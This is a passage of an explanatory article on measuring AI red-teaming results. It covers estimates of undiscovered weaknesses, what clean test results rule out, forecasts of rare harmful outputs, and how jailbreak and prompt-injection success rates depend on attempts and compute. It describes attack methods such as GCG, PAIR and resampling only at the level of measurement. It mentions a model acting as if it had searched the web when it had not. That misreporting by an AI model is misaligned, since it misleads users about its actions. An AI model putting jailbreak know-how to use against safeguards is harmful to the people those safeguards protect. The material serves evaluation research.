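*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) sets out the theory behind Good–Turing, which assumes independent draws from a single distribution. Red-teamers violate this assumption because they build on whatever has just succeeded. If Team A had repeated every new attack once to confirm it and logged both successes, its log would contain no singletons, and both estimates would wrongly imply that the search was complete. If a contest paid only for new kinds of attack, nearly every success would be a singleton, and the search would seem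 to have barely begun.

Böhme's fuzzer was adaptive too, since it favoured inputs that had opened new paths. In tests on six programs, totalling 8.2 months of fuzzing, the estimates still became more accurate as the number of inputs grew, but they could fail to predict a sudden jump in coverage. Ten minutes into one run, the fuzzer had reached 70.5% of the program's statements. The forecast for minute 15 was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%. A human team that discovers a new way around a model's safeguards could produce a similar jump.

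The rule for merging duplicates also changes the number of singletons. In the previous section's log of 20 harmful responses, at least eight of the 14 prompts worked exactly once, so if we count every prompt separately, Good–Turing estimates at least a 40% chance that the next success is new. If we merge the prompts into six templates, only template F is a singleton and the estimate falls to 5%. If we merge them into five pairs of technique and harm domain, there are no singletons and the estimate is zero. These estimates are compatible because a new prompt is much easier to find than a new technique. But a Good–Turing or Chao1 figure means little unless the team publishes its merging rule.

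Singletons may also be mistakes. Snyk (2026), which sells a code scanner, had Claude models look for vulnerabilities in software and repeated each review five times. The models reported 161 vulnerabilities missing from Snyk's reference list. Of these, 80 appeared in only one of the five runs and 22 appeared in all five. With 80 singletons, a species-counting formula would estimate that many more vulnerabilities remain to be found. But some of the 80 are probably false alarms. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the paper on the study, describes a case where a model could mistake harmless code for an exploitable weakness. False alarms tend to differ from each other, so they inflate the number of singletons. Red teams should confirm their singletons by hand before using either formula.

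The biggest problem is that the set of possible failures may have no fixed size. Böhme says that Chao1 estimates what the same fuzzer could find in the same program with unlimited time. For a red team, the equivalent is what the same people could find with the same methods against an unchanged target system, given unlimited time. If someone publishes a new technique next month, the number of weaknesses within reach goes up, and no one could have predicted the increase from the old log. Chao1 can help a team decide whether to continue a particular search, but it cannot show that a model has only 20 weaknesses left.

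### What a clean result rules out

When a test produces no failures, there are no singletons, but we can still calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a clean result rules out higher rates with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the example of AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. If a model produces no harmful output on any of them, its harm rate on such prompts could still be as high as 0.57%, or one in 174. A model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would get a clean result 59% of the time. To reduce that chance to 5%, a tester would need about 3,000 prompts.

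The rule also applies to FAR.AI's zero for Claude Fable 5. None of the 1,000 random variants was a universal jailbreak, so the share that work is probably below 0.3%, but that could still be up to 300,000 of the 100 million possible variants. The real limit is somewhat higher, because the automated judges missed some successes.

These limits hold only if the trials are independent. Benchmarks often contain many prompts written from one template, and a model that refuses one is likely to refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts then provide about as much information as 150 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

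The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts clearly differed from ordinary use. They may be closer to what real attackers send, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

### How far a clean result should change our minds

Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should shift our beliefs. Suppose a model's harm rate is either 0.001, which we consider too high, or 0.0005, which we consider acceptable. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result under the high rate divided by its probability under the low rate. For a clean result it is

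Λ₀ = [(1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005)]ⁿ,

which is 0.77 when *n* is 520. A ratio of 1 would mean no evidence at all. Someone who began with even odds should lower the probability of the high rate from 50% to about 44%.

The ratio is close to 1 partly because the two rates are close together, and partly because 520 prompts are too few to distinguish well between rates this low. Even if the acceptable rate were 0.00001, a clean result would lower the ratio only to 0.60.

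Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the most that a single result can shift our beliefs within a fixed budget. If the acceptable rate is again set at half the high one, a clean result needs 458 prompts to shift the odds tenfold towards the acceptable rate when the high rate is 1%, 4,602 when it is 0.1%, and 46,049 when it is 0.01%. If a developer cannot run more than 100,000 independent trials, a clean result cannot shift the odds even twofold when the high rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur therefore wants developers to rely on other kinds of evidence for the rarest harms, instead of larger benchmarks.

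If the 520 prompts produce exactly one harmful output, the likelihood ratio at the original rates is 1.54, which raises the probability of the high rate from 50% to 61%. At these rates, one harmful output is therefore stronger evidence than none. If the ratio between the rates stays the same, the two results are equally strong evidence when the high rate is about 0.00133, and above that, finding none is stronger evidence. This threshold is approximately ln(1/*r*) / [2*n*(1 − *r*)], where *n* is the number of prompts and *r* is the low rate divided by the high one, so it falls as the number of prompts increases.

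Kaur reports that at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. But both results are evidence for a lower rate, because 520 prompts should produce about five failures at a rate of 1% and two or three at 0.5%. By Kaur's formulas, a single failure counts against the model only if the higher of the two rates being compared is below about 0.27%. Whatever the rate, a failure that testers can reproduce proves that the model can fail in that way, while a clean result on a rare harm is almost no evidence that it can't.

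The same calculation works for adaptive red teaming if a whole campaign counts as one trial. A hundred messages that each respond to the last are still one trial, and Kaur thinks counting them separately is the most likely misuse of the method. Suppose a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence at the per-prompt rates above.

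Now suppose the campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones. The likelihood ratio is 1 whether the campaign succeeds or fails, so neither outcome helps to tell whether the model is safe. The success rate against unsafe models is 90% in both cases, so you can't judge how informative a campaign is from that rate alone.

Kaur's percentages for campaigns are illustrative. To measure them, a developer would have to run the same campaign on models known to be unsafe and on models known to be acceptable. Kaur observes that developers routinely build the unsafe kind but almost never publish how often their red team breaks it.

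### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A test that finds no failures is more informative if the testers also measure how close the model came to failing. A model may refuse a request thousands of times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five open models. When the models gave only their most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each responded harmfully to 1.6% of requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

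Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to predict failures that a small test would miss. The method has three steps:

1. For each test query, estimate the probability *p* that the model gives the harmful response.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), and take the ten highest scores.
3. Plot the logarithm of the share of queries above each score. The points often lie close to a straight line, which the tester extends to the number of queries expected in real use.

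For a deployment of 90,000 queries, the extended line gives the score that only one query in 90,000 should exceed. Converting that score back into a probability gives a forecast for the worst query.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. Across all their settings, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. However, most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's responses.

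In a later, less favourable test, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*) applied the method to toxic prompts from real users and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

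Schwarzer and Niekum write that a forecast can be too low either because the scores curve away from the straight line or because real use includes a rare kind of query that is missing from the test. They demonstrate the second problem with a game in which users try to make a model reveal a password. Specially optimised attacks make up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contains none of them, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts. This problem may explain why the method did better in the original study, where a single model wrote all the queries about each substance from the same instruction.

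Angell and colleagues report accurate forecasts of worst-case risk on unseen queries. They had a model reword 309 requests 25 times each, then split the 7,725 versions at random and used 30% to forecast the rest. Nearly every "unseen" query was therefore probably a rewording of a request already represented in that 30%, which made the test easier. Their results still show that relying on one wording is risky, because ordinary rewordings, with no attempt at a jailbreak, often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

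Developers can avoid some of these problems by testing on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took OpenAI users' conversations with earlier models and used a new model to generate the next response. They compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the actual rates after release. When the rate of a forbidden kind of content changed by at least half, this method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. Predictions from OpenAI's usual test prompts, which it had selected because they caused earlier models to misbehave, were right 54% of the time. Prompts chosen for their difficulty seem to be a poor guide to how often a model fails in ordinary use.

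Some forecasts were still far off. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had searched the web, in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. They also point out that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. The chance of seeing one is about 10%.

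Automated red teaming can find such rare failures by searching for them. But Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, explain that the search moves away from any fixed population of prompts, so its results no longer show how likely a failure is. They therefore search in stages. For example, a tester could start with random prompts, keep the tenth that produce the most extreme responses, generate similar prompts, and again keep the most extreme tenth. After three rounds, the remaining responses represent about one in 1,000 of the original population. They used this method to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive output, with as few as 200 tests per estimate. Their prompts are artificial strings of words and word fragments, so the probabilities can be used to compare models under the same conditions but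 do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

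## Success rates and the number of attempts

A model that refuses a harmful request once may comply on the tenth try or the hundredth. An attack success rate (ASR) therefore depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, which in published results ranges from one per attacker goal to several hundred.

### Three rates from one test

Suppose a red team tries ten attacker goals 20 times each. The first attempt succeeds on one goal. By the end, 14 of the 200 attempts have succeeded, and they cover four goals. The team could report any of three rates:

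| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-attempt rate | Goals achieved on the first attempt, divided by all goals | 1/10 = 10% |
| *K*-attempt rate, here with *K* = 20 | Goals with at least one success in *K* attempts, divided by all goals | 4/10 = 40% |
| Per-attempt rate | Successful attempts, divided by all attempts | 14/200 = 7% |

If attempts are independent and every goal gets the same number, the one-attempt rate and the per-attempt rate estimate the same quantity, and the per-attempt rate is more precise because it uses more data. But if the attacker learns from refusals, later attempts are stronger than the first, so the two rates measure different things.

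They also differ if the team stops working on a goal after the first success. Many automated methods do this, as Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* points out. Suppose half the goals succeed on 50% of attempts and the other half never succeed. Ten attempts at every goal give a per-attempt rate of 25%. With early stopping, the easy goals take two attempts each on average while the hard ones still take ten. The per-attempt rate therefore drops to about 8%, although the ten-attempt rate stays the same.

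The name of an attack can suggest the wrong rate. Anthropic tested its browser agent with what it calls a "Best-of-N" attacker, and reports a success rate of 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. This is a per-attempt rate, although "Best of N" sounds like a *K*-attempt rate. According to the model's system card, the developer's report on its safety tests, the attacker had 100 attempts in each web environment, and the rate is a percentage of the attacks the model encountered. The share of environments where at least one attack worked could be much higher.

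### From one attempt to many

If each attempt at a goal has probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that *K* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ᴷ, as in the earlier calculation for clean test results. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

With *p* = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% for 10 attempts and 39.5% for 50. For 392 attempts, 0.99³⁹² is about 0.02, so the chance is about 98%. An attack that almost always fails on a single attempt can therefore have a success rate close to 100% if the team makes enough attempts and counts only the best one.

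The number 392 comes from a comparison in a 2024 paper by Huang and colleagues. They reported that their attack succeeded on 89% of requests against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for an older attack called GCG. GCG searches for a string of characters to add to the request. Huang's method keeps the request unchanged and varies the decoding settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words.

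Chouldechova and colleagues worked out from the paper how each success rate was produced. For GCG, Huang and colleagues ran 500 search steps on each request and generated one response with the final string. For their own method, they generated eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in total, and judged only the one a scoring model picked as most promising. The 0.89 for their method is therefore close to a 392-attempt rate, while the 0.31 for GCG is a one-attempt rate. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 attempts too, using the strings it found during the search. Huang's method might still have done better, but we can't tell from the published figures.

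Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether decoding settings affected success rates by generating 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. The success rate for one attempt stayed at about 0.2 except at the most random settings. But the rate for 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random, so the gain came from combining random settings with many attempts.

### Resampling as a baseline

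If repeated attempts raise the success rate on their own, a new jailbreak should at least beat an attacker who keeps resending the plain request. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this baseline on Llama 2 7B Chat, using the 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had used to compare 17 jailbreak methods. They sampled 50 responses to each unmodified request at a very random setting, and 83% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. The best of the 17 methods had a reported success rate of 88%, also counting any success in about 50 attempts, and most of the others were below 60%.

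Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little. Many of the 160 requests were also not really harmful, which makes 0.83 a poor measure of danger. It still works as a baseline because the jailbreaks were tested on the same requests. The experiment exposes a fault in how researchers measured attacks, but the Llama 2 models date from 2023, so it doesn't show how easily attacks succeed against today's models.

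Papers that describe attempts often use the same term for different calculations. Suppose three prompt templates each work on a different one of three goals. If a goal counts as achieved when any template works, the success rate is 100%. If the team picks the single best template and applies it to every goal, the rate is 33%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers have called both of these "Top-1". The second rate comes out too high if the team picks the template using the same goals it reports results on, since a template can look best partly by luck.

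### Why equal averages diverge

The formula above assumes that every goal has the same chance of success. When goals differ in difficulty, the *K*-attempt rate is the average of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᴷ over all goals, where *pᵢ* is the chance for goal *i*. Three models with the same one-attempt rate can then end up far apart:

| Model | Chance of success on each attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
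|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% on every goal | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| B | 20% on half the goals, 0% on the rest | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| C | 100% on one goal in ten, 0% on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Further attempts only help on goals the attacker hasn't yet achieved. Against model C, the attacker achieves every possible goal on the first try, so more attempts don't raise the success rate. The attacker eventually achieves every goal against model A.

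If attempts are independent, a given one-attempt rate is consistent with a limited range of *K*-attempt rates. The *K*-attempt rate is highest when every goal is equally difficult, as with model A, and lowest when attempts on each goal either always succeed or always fail, as with model C. The Llama 2 experiment showed the same effect within a single model. More random settings lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it from near zero on others. The average chance of success hardly changed, but the 49-attempt rate rose.

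Cisco found a similar divergence between two newer models. Single messages succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% against GPT-5.4. When the attacker could continue the conversation, the rates were 11.16% and 24.68%. But continuing the conversation changes the attack as well as adding attempts. Three Amazon Nova models had lower rates in the longer conversations, which can't happen when an attacker keeps the same first attempt and only adds more.

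### The Claude Opus 4.5 curve

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, Anthropic explains that Gray Swan measured success after one, ten and 100 attempts on its Agent Red Teaming benchmark. Gray Swan took the attacks from a public competition, choosing ones that had worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the three success rates as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0%.

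If every goal had a 4.7% chance on each independent attempt, the success rates would be about 38% at ten attempts and 99% at 100. The real curve flattens much sooner, so success was concentrated in some of the goals. A simple model in which 63% of goals had a 7.5% chance per attempt and the rest had none fits all three figures well, giving rates of 4.7% at one attempt, 34% at ten and 63% at 100. The same pattern could also arise if attempts at one goal tended to fail together, for example because the attacks were similar.

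Three data points can't show whether the remaining 37% of goals were impossible to achieve. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of success per attempt, they would add less than half a percentage point to the success rate at 100 attempts, but most would be achieved within 10,000 attempts.

The curve also shows that estimating a per-attempt rate from a *K*-attempt rate can be misleading. Promptfoo suggests the formula 1 − (1 − ASR)^(1/*K*), but warns that it assumes attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. For 63.0% at 100 attempts, the formula gives about 1%, but the measured one-attempt rate was 4.7%.

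VentureBeat presents the three figures as coding results and as evidence of how resistance declines when an attacker learns from its failures. The card reports a separate test of this, in which an adaptive attacker called Shade targeted coding agents. The attack success rate against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking was 0.3% at one attempt and 10.0% at 200. Confusing the two tests makes the model look about 15 times as vulnerable on the first attempt as it was in the coding test.

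A "1 attempt" success rate can be an average over many attempts. In the same card's computer-use test, the "1 attempt" rate for Opus 4.5 without extended thinking was 0.71%. The test probably had 14 scenarios, because the 200-attempt rates are all multiples of one-fourteenth and Anthropic's later version has 14. A single attempt at each scenario could only give 0%, 7.1%, 14.3% and so on, so the 0.71% must average many attempts at each.

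### How a newer system card reports attempts

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 labels its rates more clearly. For attacks by Shade, it gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success in 200 attempts. These are results for a stronger version of the attacker in coding and for the usual version in computer use, all with extended thinking and without the extra safeguards that inspect incoming material for injected instructions:

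| Model | Coding: attempts | Coding: scenarios | Computer use: attempts | Computer use: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 |

In coding, the scenario counts are so close to the maximum that they hide most of the difference between the models, and they can also hide the effect of a defence. The extra safeguards reduced the share of successful attempts against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded in all 40 scenarios. This defence would make little difference to an attacker with 200 attempts, but an attacker with only one would succeed far less often.

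In computer use, the ranking of the top two models depends on whether one counts successful attempts or the scenarios in which they occurred. Opus 5 had five successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one scenario, while Fable 5.1 had two in 2,800, each in a different scenario. Anthropic treats the models as comparable because the difference in successful attempts is within the noise, which is clearly right with so few successes.

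The coding figures for Fable 5.1 also include responses from a second model, because Anthropic's system passes a request to the older Claude Opus 4.8 when a safety filter blocks it. This happened to about 64% of requests in the stronger coding test, including all those where an attack succeeded. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

The card includes a curve from Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark too, this time at one, ten and 15 attempts:

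| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. These gaps are large, but the Fable 5.1 curve comes from only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, so its exact shape is uncertain. Its 1.0% is also not comparable with the 63.0% for Opus 4.5, because the benchmark is different and the curve stops at 15 attempts instead of 100.

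Other developers have published less on this. A second VentureBeat article reports that the success rate of Promptfoo's attacks on GPT-5.2 rose from a 4.3% baseline to 78.5% in longer conversations, and that OpenAI's system card had no equivalent figures.

### One attempt on the Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker makes developers easier to compare because Gray Swan tests their models on the same private benchmarks. Its one-attempt success rates for chemical and biological misuse cover 54 models. In November 2026, the rate for biological misuse was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon.

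These figures rank the models for an attacker who tries once. Under the limits described earlier, the success rate over ten independent attempts could be anywhere from 2.9% to 25% for Astra and from 6.2% to 47% for Neon. The ranges overlap, so the order could reverse if Neon's failures are concentrated in a few requests and Astra's are spread across many. Nothing suggests this, but one-attempt rates can't rule it out.

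The tracker also reports on competitions, where it counts each message from a participant as an attempt, so someone who succeeds with the tenth message of a conversation has made ten attempts and succeeded once. In the contest of November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and broke a model 157,308 times, a success rate of 2.8%. The misuse benchmarks include attacks that take several messages, so an attempt there can presumably be a whole conversation. If so, a rate of 2.8% would describe a different level of vulnerability in a benchmark than in a contest.

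Counting people gives another picture again. About 26% of the participants broke at least one model.

### Confidence intervals when attempts cluster

Attempts at the same goal tend to succeed or fail together, and so do prompts written from the same template. Standard confidence intervals ignore this correlation, so they are usually too narrow for a claim about goals in general.

In the browser test in the Fable 5.1 card, the attacker made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, and 29 of the 1,100 attempts (2.64%) succeeded. If we treat the attempts as independent, the approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7% to 3.6%. But all 29 successes came from ten scenarios, which suggests that attempts within a scenario were not independent.

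To allow for this, we calculate a success rate for each scenario and treat those 110 rates as the data. The standard error is their standard deviation divided by √110. The card doesn't say how the successes were divided among the ten scenarios, but we can work out the extremes:

| Treatment of the 29 successes | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| All attempts independent | 1.7% to 3.6% |
| Spread as evenly as possible over ten scenarios | 1.1% to 4.2% |
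| Concentrated as much as possible in two of the ten | 0.1% to 5.2% |

The 1,100 attempts therefore provide about as much information as 150 to 400 independent ones. Running each scenario 100 times instead of ten would not reduce the uncertainty much, because most of it comes from the choice of scenarios. The wider intervals are needed for claims about browser use in general, but not for measuring how the model does on these 110 scenarios. They also depend on the assumption that the scenarios are a random sample, although Anthropic curated them.

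*K*-attempt rates avoid the clustering problem because each scenario counts once. At least one attack worked in ten of the 110 scenarios, or 9.1%, with an interval of about 5% to 16%. Counting this way also makes the sample smaller, which widens the interval. In the computer-use test, at least one attack worked in two of 14 scenarios, and the interval runs from 4% to 40%.

A comparison between two models can be more precise if both faced the same scenarios. The tester subtracts one model's success rate from the other's in each scenario, then calculates the standard error of those differences. This removes the variation caused by some scenarios being harder for both models. In the browser test, 29 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 23 against Opus 5, but outsiders can't do this calculation without the results for each scenario.

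### The case for the whole curve

No single number of attempts suits every reader. VentureBeat contrasts a phishing campaign, which reaches millions of people once each, with a government's hackers, who may try thousands of variations on one target. The phishing campaign is closer to a one-attempt rate, and the hacking to a rate at a very large *K*. A curve of success rate against number of attempts lets each reader find the relevant point and shows whether the ranking of two models changes as attempts increase.

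How quickly the curve levels off also depends on how the chance of success varies from goal to goal. If the chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of goals still unachieved after *K* attempts would be 1/(*K* + 1), or about 9% after ten attempts and 1% after 100. If every goal had a 50% chance, which gives the same one-attempt rate, only 0.1% would be left after ten.

Publishing the curve takes little extra work once a team has run the attempts. If a goal had *c* successes in *n* independent attempts, the chance that a random *K* of them include at least one success is

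1 − C(*n* − *c*, *K*) / C(*n*, *K*),

where C(*n*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* attempts from *n*. With two successes in 200 attempts, the ten-attempt rate for that goal is 9.8%. Averaging over goals gives one point on the curve, and repeating the calculation for other values of *K* gives the rest.

This doesn't work for an attacker that learns as it goes, because the order of its attempts matters. The team should instead record which attempt first succeeded on each goal. The team can plot the full curve from those numbers, up to the point where it stopped, even if it abandoned each goal after the first success. Promptfoo also recommends reporting the median and 95th percentile of the number of attempts to success.

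Success rates after many attempts may exaggerate the danger. Anthropic calls its 200-attempt tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking and risk detection each time they try. That is a good reason not to use the 200-attempt rate as a headline, but readers can discount it if they also see the rates for fewer attempts.

A more serious limitation is that each curve measures only one attacker's success. In automated attacks on frontier models, AI4I (2026) found that adaptive attacks usually succeeded within one or two rounds of revision, so further rounds added little. Fixed templates, such as encodings and role-play, succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in about 50,000 attempts against each model. An attacker using only those templates would have produced a nearly flat curve close to zero, even for models that the adaptive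 attacker could break in a round or two. A flat curve may therefore reflect only the limits of the attacker's methods.

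## Effort, cost and attacker skill

An attempt can be a template that a program sends in under a second, or a message that an expert spent an afternoon writing. A success rate counts each as one attempt. A discovery rate accounts for the difference by dividing the number of findings by the effort spent finding them. Red teams measure effort in queries (attempts), tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), computation, dollars or expert hours.

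### Choosing a unit of effort

Suppose a company has an expert attack its chatbot by hand for a week and also runs an automated search. The models cost $10 per million tokens, and the expert costs $100 an hour.

| | Automated search | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 30 | 12 |
| Attempts | 20,000 | 400 |
| Tokens | 10 million | 2 million |
| Expert hours | 5 | 40 |
| Total cost | $600 | $4,020 |
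| Findings per 1,000 attempts | 1.5 | 30 |
| Findings per million tokens | 3 | 6 |
| Findings per expert hour | 6 | 0.3 |
| Findings per $100 | 5 | 0.3 |

The expert finds 20 times as many vulnerabilities per attempt as the automated search, but only twice as many per token, because the expert's conversations are longer. The automated search finds 20 times as many per expert hour. It also finds more per dollar, but only because the total includes labour. If the company counted only the cost of tokens, the expert would have 60 findings per $100 and the automated search would have 30.

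The best unit of effort depends on which resource is scarce. A developer with a small red team cares about expert hours, while an attacker who expects the company to ban their account cares about the number of queries.

When teams stop at their first success, the average of their reported success rates overstates the true rate. Suppose many teams attack the same system and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. A team that succeeds on its fifth attempt reports a rate of 20%, and one that needs 300 attempts reports 0.3%. If *p* is the true chance, the average of these reported rates is −*p* ln *p* / (1 − *p*), which is 4.7% here, almost five times too high. Dividing the teams' total successes by their total attempts removes most of the error.

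A team that stops at the first success also can't tell a system with one easy weakness from a system with thirty. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has released optstop, a tool that keeps testing where the uncertainty is high and stops once an estimate is precise or stable enough.

### Campaigns that never succeed

Many red teams report the time to first success, but some campaigns end without a success. Statisticians call such a result censored, because the time to success is known only to be longer than the campaign. *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine, where a patient may leave a study, or the study may end, before the event being studied occurs.

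Suppose five teams attack the same system. Three succeed, after 2, 5 and 9 hours, and two give up, after 4 and 10 hours. The three successes took 5.3 hours on average, but that average excludes the two teams that failed, so it makes the system look weaker than it is.

The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard tool of survival analysis, uses all five campaigns:

1. At 2 hours, one of the five teams succeeds, so the estimated chance that the system is still unbroken falls to 80%.
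2. At 4 hours, a team gives up. The estimate doesn't change, but only three teams are left.
3. At 5 hours, one of the three succeeds, and the estimate falls by a third to 53%.
4. At 9 hours, one of the remaining two succeeds, and the estimate halves to 27%.

The estimate first drops below 50% at 9 hours, so the median time to success is 9 hours. If we also assume that the chance of success is the same in every hour, the average time is the total hours worked divided by the number of successes, or 30/3 = 10 hours. Both calculations assume that the teams that gave up were no further from success than the others. If a team stopped because nothing seemed to work, the true times are probably longer.

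*Helpful to a Fault* uses survival analysis to measure how many strategies an attacker needs to achieve a goal, and treats a goal that is never achieved as needing infinitely many. It summarises each agent by the area under its discovery curve, up to the last strategy tested. This area is larger when successes come early. Areas from two tests are comparable only if both tests allowed the same number of strategies.

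### Measuring cost in computation

Cryptographers rate a system by its work factor, the computational effort needed to break it. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) applies this idea to language models and measures effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Running a model takes about 2*NL* FLOPs, where *N* is the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) and *L* is the number of tokens. A 250-token response from a model with 8 billion parameters therefore takes about 4 trillion FLOPs (4 TFLOPs).

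They tested ten open models with up to ten steps per request, using three kinds of attack:

- JailBroken wraps the request in one of eight templates, chosen at random at each step.
- PAIR, as described earlier, uses an attacker model, so its cost includes running that model.
- GCG, also described earlier, tests 128 candidate strings of characters at every step, which makes each step far more expensive.

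Ehghaghi and colleagues ran each combination of model and attack on the 200 requests in HarmBench, with ten random seeds. A judge model checked every response, and the attack stopped at the first success.

The risk-compute curve plots the share of requests broken (a *K*-attempt rate) against the average computation spent per request, with one point for each limit on the number of steps. The compute to 50% risk is the average computation at the first tested limit where the attack has broken at least half the requests. If the attack doesn't break half of them within ten steps, the value is infinite.

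The table gives the success rate after ten steps, followed by the compute to 50% risk in TFLOPs.

| Model | JailBroken | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, base | 100%, 9.2 | 100%, 11.2 | 100%, 59.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B, SFT | 50%, 52.4 | 42%, never | 31%, never |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 67%, 40.9 | 75%, 79.9 | 52%, 521.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, RLVR | 90%, 25.7 | 79%, 72.4 | 54%, 503.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99%, 8.2 | 99%, 15.5 | 99%, 20.0 |
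| Qwen2.5 3B | 98%, 13.4 | 97%, 33.9 | 81%, 173.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94%, 22.8 | 97%, 38.9 | 73%, 399.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 86%, 21.2 | 98%, 31.3 | 36%, never |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 83%, 24.5 | 75%, 44.8 | 67%, 189.0 |

The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. The four Tulu 3 models are the same model at successive stages of training: before any safety training (base), after learning from example answers (SFT), after learning from pairs of better and worse answers (DPO), and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers (RLVR). SafeRL is Qwen3 4B with extra safety training.

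Attacks with similar success rates can require very different amounts of computation. PAIR succeeded on 75% of requests against both Tulu 3 DPO and Qwen3 4B SafeRL, but reaching 50% took 79.9 TFLOPs against Tulu and 44.8 against Qwen. All three attacks succeeded every time against the base Tulu model, but GCG used 6.4 times as much computation as JailBroken to reach 50%.

Much of the difference in how much computation it takes to attack different models comes from their size. By the 2*NL* formula, an 8B model takes twice as much computation per token as a 4B model, even if both are equally easy to break. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that GCG needed 20 times as much computation against Qwen2.5 7B as against the 0.5B version, which is about one-fifteenth of the size. Most of that increase therefore comes from the extra computation in each step. The larger model was also harder to break, with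 GCG succeeding 73% of the time, compared with 99% against the smaller one.

The computation required for JailBroken rose only 2.8-fold between the same two models, partly because the formula includes the judge. The judge is an 8B model in every test and uses far more computation than the smallest target. A real attacker could read the responses instead of using a judge.

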